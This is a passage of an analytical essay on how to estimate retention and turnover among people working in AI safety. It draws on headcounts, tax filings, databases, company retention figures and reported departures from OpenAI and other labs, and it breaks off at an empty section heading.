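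In a rough calculation in the 2017 review, 80,000 Hours assumed that each of its hundred larger plan changes influenced 30 years of work, or 3,000 years in total, which was 158 times the staff time it had spent. This assumes that nobody leaves. At a constant exit rate of 4.4 percent a year, the average person would work for about 16 of the 30 years, and the total would be about 1,650 years. At 12 percent a year, the average would be about 8 years and the total about 770.

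The organization also gave a more cautious estimate of 200 years, which assumes that its advice only brought each career forward by two years. Retention matters much less to this estimate, since most people would still be there after two years. The organization's later unit of impact, the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year, is roughly the value of one year's work in the most productive part of a career. Adding up these years over a career again requires an assumption about how long people will stay.

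### The AI safety census

80,000 Hours invited everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI to fill out what it called a census in 2024. The invitation covered people in research, engineering, governance, operations and field-building, including those already working in AI safety. Respondents had to give a name, an email address and a LinkedIn page or CV. The other questions were optional, and someone with an up-to-date LinkedIn page could finish in two minutes. In 2026 the organization moved the form to its user portal.

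Despite its name, the form is mainly a recruitment tool. 80,000 Hours told respondents that it would share their details with hiring organizations and people looking for a co-founder. By 2024 it had shared the "results" of a similar survey from two years earlier with more than 150 organizations and individuals. These results were individual candidates' answers rather than statistics about the workforce.

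A participant in the 2026 forum discussion of mental health in AI safety wrote that, as far as they could tell, 80,000 Hours had not published totals showing how many respondents had permanent jobs, fellowships or grants, or no work. The invitation contains no promise of such totals, which is consistent with the participant's impression but doesn't prove that none exist.

Totals from the form would in any case be hard to interpret, because people looking for work have more reason to fill it out. For example, in a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 700 have permanent posts and 300 are on short contracts. If 20 percent of the permanent staff and 60 percent of those on short contracts respond, 56 percent of respondents will be on short contracts, compared with 30 percent of the field. People who have left the field, for a job at a bank for instance, have little reason to respond.

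The form could be more useful as a starting point for a retention study, because it would give researchers a list of people who were working in AI safety on a known date, most of them with a LinkedIn page to check later. 80,000 Hours could check two or three years later whether their jobs had changed and publish only totals, though it would presumably need respondents' permission because the invitation did not describe this use. The results would apply to people who fill out such forms, who may be less settled than the rest of the field.

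### Other advisers and funders

80,000 Hours wrote in its 2018 review that it aimed mainly at graduates aged 20 to 35. Successif and High Impact Professionals work largely with people with established careers, and Probably Good advises people interested in a broader range of causes. Drop-out rates among 80,000 Hours' users may not apply to the other three organizations' clients. An experienced manager can usually return to a previous occupation more easily than a recent graduate, but has also given up more to change careers.

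Turnover can raise an adviser's placement count. If an adviser helps a client get a job at one safety organization, and then another when the client quits after ten months, that counts as two placements, while a client who stays in the first job for five years counts as one. A fixed follow-up date for each client would correct this.

Funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Long-Term Future Fund have given grants to individuals moving into AI safety. Grants have advantages over advice calls for measuring retention, because the funder knows who received the money, what they planned to do, and when the grant starts and ends. But a report written at the end of a grant covers a period when the recipient was paid to stay in the field. A follow-up six or twelve months later, when the money has gone, is more informative.

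Grant renewals are a poor substitute for checking later what grantees are doing. Suppose a funder supports 100 people for a year, after which 40 find jobs in AI safety, 30 apply for another grant and 30 leave the field. True retention is 70 percent, but the funder automatically hears only from the 30 who reapply. It would report 30 percent if it counted everyone else as lost, and 100 percent if it assumed everyone else had found work in the field.

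A funder could also track rejected applicants, who gave the same kind of information on their application forms. This would show whether grantees were more likely to be in the field later, although some of the difference would arise because funders choose the applicants they think most promising. The fairest comparison would be with applicants who were narrowly rejected.

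## Headcounts of the whole field

A headcount includes people missing from alumni records and advisers' files, but it doesn't track individuals from one year to the next. The most commonly cited figures, about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025, come from Stephen McAleese. The field has clearly grown, but neither his totals nor his growth curves show how many people left over that period.

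### How McAleese counted

For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese listed organizations, estimated how many people at each worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, and added them up. He got about 300 people in technical research and 100 in governance, policy and similar work. The source he trusted most was web pages that name an organization's researchers, followed by what staff told him, authors' names collected from publications, and LinkedIn's estimates of staff size. To find people outside the listed organizations, he looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety, in about the past six months, which added about 80 people.

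Most of the earlier estimates he found put the technical field at between 50 and 200 people. 80,000 Hours had estimated 300 people in total, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,500. He also quoted a figure of 450 highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety in 2021, which is more than his own worldwide total a year later. Presumably that count defined working on AI safety more loosely.

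Readers mostly challenged the non-technical number. One argued for about 55 people instead of 93, partly because two listed organizations had no full-time non-technical researchers. McAleese deleted those two and lowered several other estimates, but he also added organizations he had missed, and the total stayed at about 100.

He used much the same method for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, with longer lists of about 70 technical and 49 non-technical organizations that he found through web searches and an AI research tool. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" of its FTEs. The guesses added up to 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. When a reader noticed that the research nonprofit Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, he replaced the two entries with one of 30.

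### What the counts leave out

Some readers with inside knowledge of the listed organizations disputed McAleese's counts. One at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, not 10. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Someone who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that about a quarter of its work was relevant, which suggests that McAleese's count of 25 there was too high.

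The reader from the university group objected more broadly that McAleese had counted only people at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. Many academics work on safety without using the label, and the list left out several Chinese institutes, including some that do use the label. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the field. This matters for retention because a researcher who moves from a listed nonprofit to an unlisted university group disappears from the count without leaving the field.

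Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. The closest is a remark in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), a post announcing a training programme by Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support people entering the field. It puts the field at "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in other roles. The field can't plausibly have doubled or tripled in the seven months after McAleese's count, so either the two sources define researchers differently or at least one of them is very inaccurate.

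Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people focused on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. McAleese's 2025 lists include about 110 FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined, 20 of them in governance.

### How fast the field grew

The two totals imply faster growth than the rates McAleese fitted.

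| Group | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth implied by the totals | Yearly growth McAleese fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Whole field | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | not given |

Part of the growth between the totals comes from counting more organizations. The 2022 technical list had 20 organizations, but 39 of the technical organizations in the 2025 list already existed in 2022, according to their founding dates. The 2022 list therefore missed almost half of them, although McAleese may have counted some of their researchers among the 80 others. If McAleese had used a longer list and counted 400 technical workers in 2022 instead of 300, technical growth would have been 14 percent a year.

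The non-technical figures are even harder to compare. Organizations that existed by 2022 account for 294 of the FTEs in the 2025 table, nearly three times the number McAleese counted in 2022. Some of them have certainly hired since then. But his last estimate for the Leverhulme Centre in 2022 was 4 people, and the 2025 table lists 25, which looks more like a change in what he counted than six-fold growth. I would not rely much on the 71 percent, or on the 40 percent that depends on it.

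A different problem with the fitted rates is that McAleese had no staff numbers for past years. In 2025 he assumed each organization had had its current number of staff every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety FTEs in 2010. In 2022 he had assumed each organization grew linearly from zero. We can apply both assumptions to the 2025 technical list, starting from the ten organizations on it that existed by 2016.

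| Assumption about past staff | Technical FTEs in 2016 | Technical FTEs in 2025 | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the current number | 108 | 604 | 21% |
| Straight-line rise from zero | 26 | 604 | 42% |

The growth rate calculated from the same list is 21 or 42 percent, depending on a guess about past headcounts. McAleese's 2025 guess is probably too high for the early years. The model had about 50 people doing this kind of work in 2015, but one reader who had been around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too many.

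The table also weakens an argument that the field is much larger than 1,100. A reader noticed that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 technical researchers in the first post to over 100 in the second. The reader suggested that each new count finds people the last one overlooked, so the 2025 count might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. But the change of assumption is enough to explain the whole increase, so the revision isn't good evidence of an undercount. The 2025 count may still be too low for the reasons other readers gave.

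Neither assumption allows for turnover. Under the 2025 assumption, an existing organization never grows or shrinks, so the total changes only when an organization is founded or closes. Closures account for 25 FTEs in the entire technical dataset, 10 of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). McAleese closed MIRI's technical entry in 2024 and opened a new one with 5 FTEs among the advocacy organizations.

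This can hide large changes, as it does for OpenAI. McAleese counted 10 safety researchers there in 2022. A later comment on his post, citing the team's co-leader Jan Leike, gave about 20 for the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The 2025 list has 15, so the model shows 15 for every year since 2016 and omits the rise and fall in headcount, including the departures in 2024.

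### Entries minus exits

Even perfect headcounts for every year would not reveal how many people left. If *N*₀ people are in the field at the start of a year and *N*₁ at the end, then

*N*₁ − *N*₀ = entries − exits.

Dividing by *N*₀ turns these into rates. Growth *g* equals the entry rate *e* minus the exit rate *x*, so *e* = *g* + *x*. If the field grows 21 percent, an exit rate of 5 percent implies an entry rate of 26 percent, and an exit rate of 25 percent implies an entry rate of 46 percent. Moves between organizations in the field cancel out.

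Here are the two cases for a technical field of 600 people.

| | Exits of 5% a year | Exits of 25% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who leave in the first year | 30 | 150 |
| People who join in the first year | 156 | 276 |
| Size of the field after one year | 726 | 726 |
| Size of the field after five years | about 1,560 | about 1,560 |
| Members of the original 600 still there after five years | about 460 | about 140 |

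Two fields with the same headcount every year but different turnover would need very different amounts of recruiting and training, and their typical levels of experience would differ too. This assumes that everyone within a field has the same chance of leaving, whereas newcomers probably leave faster. An FTE count can also change when nobody joins or leaves. If 20 people go from full-time to half-time, it falls by 10.

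Headcounts are more useful when combined with data on how long people have been in the field. The spread of tenures reflects the growth rate plus the exit rate, so researchers can estimate exits by subtracting growth. If a survey found that the median worker had been in the field for 1.5 years, and rates were steady, annual growth of 21 percent would imply that about 24 percent of people leave each year, while growth of 40 percent would imply about 12 percent. Unless growth is measured better than existing counts allow, even an excellent tenure survey would leave the exit rate uncertain by a factor of two.

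### Fellowship places against the headcount

The projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026 comes from the Kairos and Constellation post and covers 20 programmes, including MATS, ERA, GovAI and the Anthropic Fellows Program. According to a footnote, it draws on a separate analysis that used public and private information and extrapolated from actual figures through late 2024. The post adds about 300 fellows from seven programmes for other work, including journalism, policy placements and entrepreneurship.

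These numbers are large compared with a field of 1,100, but a fellowship place is much less than a year of work. A MATS place lasts ten weeks, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026). If all the research places were full-time and ten weeks long, they would add up to between 385 and 480 FTEs over the year. Extensions would raise the figure and part-time programmes would lower it. McAleese lists 20 FTEs for MATS, fewer than the number of fellows in a single cohort, so he seems to have left most fellows out of the 1,100.

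The comparison limits how many fellows can be staying. A field of 1,100 people that grows 21 percent in a year adds 231 people. If 5 percent of the field leaves that year, it needs 286 entrants, and if 25 percent leaves, it needs 506. Even 506 is only 20 to 25 percent of the projected places. So if most fellows go on to work in the field, at least one of the other numbers must be wrong.

Some people do more than one fellowship, so suppose the places go to 1,800 different people and nobody enters the field by any other route. The implied exit rate then depends heavily on the size of the field and on how many fellows go on to work in it.

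| Size of the field | Exit rate if half the fellows enter | Exit rate if a quarter enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,100 | 61% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 24% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 9% | impossible, as too few enter |

An exit rate of 61 percent is hard to believe, because most traced alumni of selective programmes appear to stay. If half the fellows enter the field, the more likely explanations are that it is larger than McAleese's count or growing faster than 21 percent. But the number of places is a projection, and the share of fellows who enter is unknown for most of the 20 programmes. Many of the programmes are much less selective than MATS, and some of their participants may already have been working in the field or never have planned a career in it. The calculation can only rule out some combinations of figures.

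### Archived staff lists

McAleese looked at each team page once. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many web pages, so a researcher could compare the names on the same team page over several years. If a nonprofit's page has 20 names in January 2024 and 28 in January 2025, and 16 names appear on both, then 4 people left and 12 joined. The headcount alone would show only a gain of 8. Looking up the 4 people who left would show whether they had left the field or only the organization.

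Comparing saved copies of staff pages misses anyone who arrived and left between two copies. Some organizations don't name all their staff, and others list advisers or fellows beside employees, so the end of a fellowship can look like a resignation. The pages also go out of date, as LinkedIn profiles do. Still, the method needs no cooperation from the organizations and can cover past years.

### Payroll figures in tax filings

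Most US nonprofits file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, which reports how many people the organization employed during the calendar year, including those who left during the year. Subtracting the number of staff at the end of the year gives the number who left, and subtracting the number at the start gives the number hired.

MIRI employed 32 people in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of its filings. Intellispect presents this as a figure for December, but the count on the form covers the whole year. If archived staff pages showed a hypothetical 24 employees at the start of 2022 and 27 at the end, then 8 people joined (32 minus 24) and 5 left (32 minus 27). Turnover would be 5 divided by the average headcount of 25.5, or about 20 percent. The subtraction would fail if the staff pages included contractors or people abroad who were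 not on the US payroll.

A headcount of researchers can leave out much of an organization's staff. McAleese's 2025 list gives MIRI 10 technical FTEs for 2022, but the filing shows 32 people on its payroll. Some of the other 22 probably worked in operations or communications, and some may have been there for only part of the year.

Spending is a poorer guide to staff numbers. MIRI's expenses rose 23 percent, from $5.3 million in 2022 to $6.51 million in 2024, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Over the same period, McAleese's lists show MIRI shrinking from 10 FTEs to 5. MIRI may have hired people he didn't count or spent more per person, but the expense totals don't show which.

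These records are easy to collect in bulk. Electronically filed returns are available as machine-readable files that include officers' names, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's page on the AI-testing nonprofit METR. A researcher could extract the employee count for every US nonprofit on McAleese's lists and check which officers' names recur each year, though senior people may well stay longer than junior ones. The returns arrive late; Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, is dated November 2025. Many employers don't file them at all, including the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which together have 120 of McAleese's 604 technical FTEs.

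### A register of start and end dates

AI Watch, a public database of people and the positions they have held, tries to record when each position began and ended. Its yearly table shows 931 starts and 310 ends in 2021, and 717 starts and 315 ends in 2022. If every position without an end date were still filled, about 3,700 positions would have been filled at the start of 2021, and the 310 that ended that year would be about 8 percent of that number.

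The 8 percent figure can't be used as an exit rate. Of the 9,061 positions, 6,172 have no end date, either because the person is still there or because nobody recorded the departure. AI Watch warns that the table will be useful only in the future. If AI Watch recorded only half of the positions that ended in 2021, the true rate for that year would be at least 17 percent. The table also counts positions rather than people, so someone who changes employers adds an ending without leaving the field. It lists far too many positions for all of them to be AI safety jobs.

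In 2022 a commenter on McAleese's first post found that the database lacked several well-known researchers and at least four organizations, including GovAI and the Alignment Research Center. 80,000 Hours had used it for its estimate of 300 people. Gaps like these distort an exit rate less than a headcount, provided the missing people leave about as often as the others. Missing end dates distort an exit rate much more, because each one can make someone who left look like someone who stayed.

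## Counted departures from AI companies' safety teams

A change in headcount shows only the difference between arrivals and exits, but reporters and former employees have sometimes counted exits directly. Nearly all of these counts concern a few AI companies whose staff changes make news. In the best-known one, a former OpenAI employee estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risk had left by August 2024. Such counts include everyone who left the company, even though some went straight to another safety job.

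### From about 30 to about 16

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024. In an interview that August, he said that about 30 people at the company had been working on issues related to "AGI safety" and that only about 16 remained. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety is research on keeping such systems from causing a catastrophe. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported the loss as "nearly half", which matches his figures (14 out of 30, or 47 percent).

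This is one person's estimate, and nobody else can repeat the count because Goldman's article doesn't list the 30 people or define the group beyond that phrase. Kokotajlo had left four months before he gave the number who remained, although he still had friends doing the work. He also defined the group narrowly. In May, Fortune (2024) wrote that "many dozens" of OpenAI employees were still working on AI safety issues, a category that presumably included people who made current products safer. If the wider group had 100 members, the same 14 departures would be 14 percent of it.

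Both of his numbers are approximate. If "about 30" means 28 to 32 and "about 16" means 15 to 17, the loss was between 39 and 53 percent. This is a net loss, so if anyone joined the group during those months, more people left than the difference between the two numbers.

Later articles reported the figure less accurately. In October 2024 the journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete cited Fortune but wrote that "more than half" had left, which would take at least two more departures from a group of 30. Windows Central also wrote "more than half", but applied it to the Superalignment team, which was not the group Kokotajlo had described. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* gave the correct numbers, 14 departed and 16 remaining, but its headline rounded up to half and described every departure as a resignation, although OpenAI had dismissed at least two safety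 researchers that year.

### Fifteen names

Three months before Kokotajlo's interview, the news site Vox counted departures by name. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* reports that count, which starts in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned, as did Cullen O'Keefe, William Saunders and Kokotajlo. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks.

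Goldman named ten people who had left. Sutskever and Leike appear on both this list and the list of seven, so the two lists contain 15 different people. That is close to the 14 implied by Kokotajlo's figures, but the two counts may not cover the same people. Lawfare places Kokotajlo and O'Keefe on the governance team, while most of the others were technical researchers. Sutskever was the company's chief scientist, and it is unclear whether Kokotajlo included him among the 30.

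A list of names is easier to check than an estimate, since anyone can confirm that a particular person has left, but it is a much less reliable count. The Decoder wrote "at least seven", and commenters in online discussions that spring said they knew of other, less widely reported exits. Gizmodo kept a running list of "notable" safety advocates who had left, which by design excludes lesser-known people. None of these lists includes the people who stayed, so calculating a rate requires a denominator from another source, such as Kokotajlo's 30.

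The next jobs of six of the 15 are well documented.

| Person | After OpenAI | Still working on AI safety? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | Alignment research at Anthropic | Yes |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Director of research at the Institute for Law & AI | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development | Yes |
| John Schulman | Anthropic, then the start-up Thinking Machines from February 2025 | Yes at first, unclear later |
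| Ilya Sutskever | Founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build very powerful AI safely | Depends on the definition |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Founded an investment firm | No |

Several of the other nine joined Anthropic, but their employer alone doesn't show whether they stayed in AI safety. All 15 people left their employer, and if all nine are treated as unknown, between 1 and 10 of the 15 (7 to 67 percent) left AI safety. A stricter count that treats Sutskever's move to his own company and Schulman's second move as exits would give 3 to 12 (20 to 80 percent).

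If all 15 belonged to the group of about 30, half of the group left OpenAI and 3 to 33 percent of it left the field, or 10 to 40 percent on the stricter count. The low end seems more likely because so many went to a company with a large safety team. But the six people with documented careers are the most prominent, and prominent researchers probably find another safety job more easily than their former colleagues.

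A list drawn up before anyone left would be better, because it would include the people who stayed. Obsolete built such a list from four papers from 2019 and 2020 co-written by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI. Of 29 authors who worked at OpenAI at the time, only 5 were still there in October 2024, although some people may be counted more than once. That is a loss of around 30 percent a year. Those who left include Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who went on to found Anthropic, so this figure is also weak evidence of how many people left the field.

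### Dissolved teams

OpenAI has dissolved three teams focused on safety or the company's mission, and news reports often cite the closures as evidence that safety staff are leaving. It dissolved the first, Superalignment, in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Others from the team left in the following months, but Kokotajlo said that some who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

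In October 2024 Brundage resigned, and OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team he advised and led. The team's economic researchers moved under the new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Brundage planned to work on AI policy at a nonprofit, so the announcement counts as one known departure from OpenAI and no known departures from the field.

The third closure led to no reported departures. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere in the company and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Counting members of dissolved teams as departures would have added seven people who still worked at OpenAI. Whether the seven stayed in AI safety depends on their new roles. It is also debatable whether they had been safety staff, since OpenAI created the team to promote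 its mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

Later in 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left during another reorganization. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. The reorganization affected everyone on those teams, but the article reported only one departure.

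OpenAI's safety teams have also lost leaders to other jobs within the company. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who ran the Preparedness team for catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 to become an intern on a team working on healthcare applications, as he announced on LinkedIn. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he would probably still be involved in preparedness "in some capacity".

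These reports cover nine people who led OpenAI's safety or mission teams between 2024 and 2026. Six left the company (Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Brundage, Heidecke and Lilian Weng, who had Heidecke's job before him), and Mądry, Candela and Achiam took other roles inside it. Mądry and Candela most clearly left safety work, but a count of resignations would miss both. Weng joined Thinking Machines, where she may or may not work on safety, and Heidecke's next job is unknown. Nine people are too few to estimate a turnover rate, and reorganizations may affect leaders more than their staff.

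### Company-wide estimates

Investors and data companies estimate retention at AI companies from public profiles. The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks over 650 million professionals. It estimated how many employees were still with each company after two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that these employees were hired between 2021 and early 2023.

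Fortune (2025) also reported 80 percent for Anthropic, but as the retention rate for "employees hired over the last two years". That wording would include recent hires, who had had little time to leave, whereas TechRepublic's version measures everyone over the same length of time.

A newer analysis, from August 2026, instead compares arrivals with departures at ten companies. Zeki Data, a British company, based it on public information about 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

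| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

Neither source separates out safety staff. SignalFire's percentages cover everyone from engineers to recruiters. Zeki's analysis excludes managers and non-technical employees but still covers mostly people who build and improve AI systems. A safety team of a few dozen could lose half its members without noticeably changing either figure.

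The company-wide rates are more useful as a baseline for the OpenAI case. A loss of 18 percent a year is 14 percent over the nine months from November 2023 to August 2024, so a group of 30 would have lost about 4 people to ordinary turnover. Kokotajlo's figures imply 14 departures, more than three times as many, and rounding can't explain the difference. If the relevant group had 100 members, though, ordinary turnover would also have been about 14. That second comparison probably understates OpenAI's turnover, since the wider group must have lost some people whom Kokotajlo was not counting.

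The Zeki ratios are not retention rates, because they depend on hiring as much as on leaving. A lab that loses 5 of its 100 researchers in a year has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 60 people and 2 to 1 if it hires 10. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1, and slower hiring could have caused much of that drop even if no more people were leaving.

A growth rate makes it possible to separate the two. If *r* is the ratio of arrivals to departures and *g* is the yearly growth in staff as a fraction, turnover as a share of average staff is

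*g* / ((*r* − 1)(1 + *g*/2)).

Zeki put yearly growth in these roles at about 152 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI. Turnover would then be about 4 percent at Anthropic and 14 percent at OpenAI. The calculation is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and each ratio covers only one. For DeepMind, which grew 27 percent a year, the calculation gives turnover of 24 percent with the latest ratio and 2 percent with the 2023 ratio, so it isn't much use there.

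SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. A safety researcher who makes such a move leaves an employer but may still work in AI safety. Counting exits from OpenAI or DeepMind alone would therefore overstate losses to the field more than counting exits from Anthropic would.

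Hiring alone can plausibly explain the short tenures at Anthropic, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of high turnover. In November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the company's median employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). At Zeki's growth rate of 152 percent a year, a workforce doubles every nine months, so the median tenure would be nine months even if nobody had ever left. Zeki's rate covers only technical roles, and its close match with Kedrosky's estimate is partly luck.

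### Resignations that make the news

Exits from safety work became a regular news story in 2026. The newsletter The State of AI called the safety resignation "a recognized genre". In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left that month and wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction.

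Coxon's post drew wide attention, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, described a surge of public concern about AI risk in the days that followed, which statements by company chief executives then increased. They call Coxon "an AI researcher". People who resign over safety do not always work on safety teams, so a count based on alarming headlines will mix safety team departures with others. People who share a leaver's fears often stay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

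That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three disputed this and said they had spent their last months there pushing for more cooperation on safety across the industry. Dismissals are also employer exits, but a count of resignations would leave out these three, as well as Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, who were dismissed in 2024.

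Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in autumn 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, so two publicized resignations are a tiny number. A steady workforce of that size would lose about 560 people a year at the rate implied by SignalFire, or over 200 at the lower rate derived from Zeki's data. Most of those people wouldn't work on safety, but some would, and few of them would be named in print.

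Fame also affects who gets counted. Nolan's article on DeepMind names 13 people who left, including a Nobel laureate and the company's long-time chief scientist, and describes none of them as working on safety. The list is good evidence that well-known scientists were leaving, but it doesn't show whether DeepMind's safety team, which McAleese put at 30 people in 2025, was losing members.

People who leave in protest also have a reason to seek publicity. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff should object loudly to bad conduct and sometimes quit and speak out, partly because companies fear losing the talent they need. People who leave to raise a child or join a bank have no such reason, and exit agreements can discourage even those who leave in protest from speaking out. OpenAI did not announce Mądry's move or Candela's.

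A hypothetical example shows how much uneven reporting can distort counts of departures. In one year, 50 people leave safety teams, 10 in protest and 40 for other reasons. Reporters hear about 5 of the 10 and 1 of the 40, so protest accounts for 83 percent of reported exits (5 of 6) but 20 percent of all exits. If all the protesters keep working on AI safety elsewhere and half of the others leave the field, then 40 percent of the 50 have left the field, compared with at most one of the six in the news, or 17 percent.

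Reported resignations therefore probably overstate how common protest is and understate how many people leave safety teams and how many of those leave the field. The size of these errors may also change over time, because one dramatic exit makes editors more interested in the next. More stories in 2026 than in 2025 would not by themselves show that more people were leaving. In late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) described a bitter split between Anthropic, by then a public company, and the safety movement that helped create it. The split might lead some of Anthropic's safety staff to quit, but the company could lose many outside allies without losing any employees.

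## Why reliable figures are scarce and how they could be gathered

No organization has set out to measure retention across AI safety, so most published figures were produced for other purposes, such as advertising a programme or reporting news about OpenAI. A proper study could use the methods statisticians already use to track cancer patients and scientists, and following about 1,000 people would probably take less than one person working full-time. The harder problems are deciding whom to include and persuading people and employers to take part.

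### No agreed boundary and no register

AI Watch, a database built by Issa Rice, is the closest thing to a register of the AI safety workforce. It has no firm criteria for inclusion, but Rice generally looks for original public output about AI safety, such as an academic paper, a blog post or a substantial comment on someone else's post. Rice also includes office managers at safety organizations, but not funders. If it's unclear which employees of a company building advanced AI work on safety, Rice includes all of them, which is presumably why OpenAI has 363 entries. About 90 percent of the positions have no label for how they relate to AI safety.

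Rice acknowledges that the people missing from AI Watch are mostly independent researchers, interns and former staff of the main organizations. Omitting former staff distorts an exit rate the most. Even well-known researchers have incomplete entries. The site lists four employers for Jan Leike and two for Daniel Kokotajlo but omits OpenAI, where both worked until spring 2024. It was last updated in June 2024, and its home page includes an appeal for funding because its funder mostly pays only for updates to existing organizations.

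A register could record facts about each person, such as the kind of work they do and the share of their time they spend on safety, without settling who counts as an AI safety worker. Readers could then apply a narrow or a wide definition. A university researcher who spends a quarter of her week on AI safety would count under the wide definition but not the narrow one. If she later dropped to a tenth, the register would show the change whichever definition a reader used.

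### Employers and programmes

AI companies don't publish how many people leave their safety teams. They have little to gain from it, since low turnover would attract no attention and high turnover would bring more bad press. At small nonprofits, colleagues could work out who left from a turnover figure, since 8 percent turnover in an organization of 12 people means that one person left.

Employers could pool their figures by each privately reporting two numbers a year to an outside body, the average number of people doing safety work and the number who stopped, including those who moved to other work inside the company. The 2025 headcount found about 110 full-time equivalents on safety at four large AI companies. If 10 percent stopped each year, the combined figure would be about 11 people, which is enough to publish without exposing any one company. The companies with the fewest exits would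 presumably be the most willing to join, so the outside body would need to name the participants.

Training programmes publish results, but these are mostly about placements. Someone who had spent the summer of 2026 on an AI safety residency wrote an Effective Altruism Forum post that year about what happens after people enter the field, and pointed out that applications, completed fellowships and placements are easy to count. What happens later is harder to see. The post describes a resident who arrived well connected and nearly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional path. A programme that collected its outcomes on the last day could have missed this.

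Suppose programme A places 50 people in AI safety jobs and programme B places 40 at the same cost. Each year, 20 percent of A's remaining alumni leave the field, compared with 5 percent of B's. A places a quarter more people, but over ten years its alumni would work a total of about 223 years in the field and B's about 321, assuming people leave only at the end of a year.

Funders could ask programmes for each participant's status 12, 24 and 36 months after the programme ends, and pay for the follow-up. But programmes would then have a reason to classify doubtful cases generously, or to select people who were going to stay in the field anyway, so it would be safer for someone else to collect the data.

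### Grants, fellowships and payrolls

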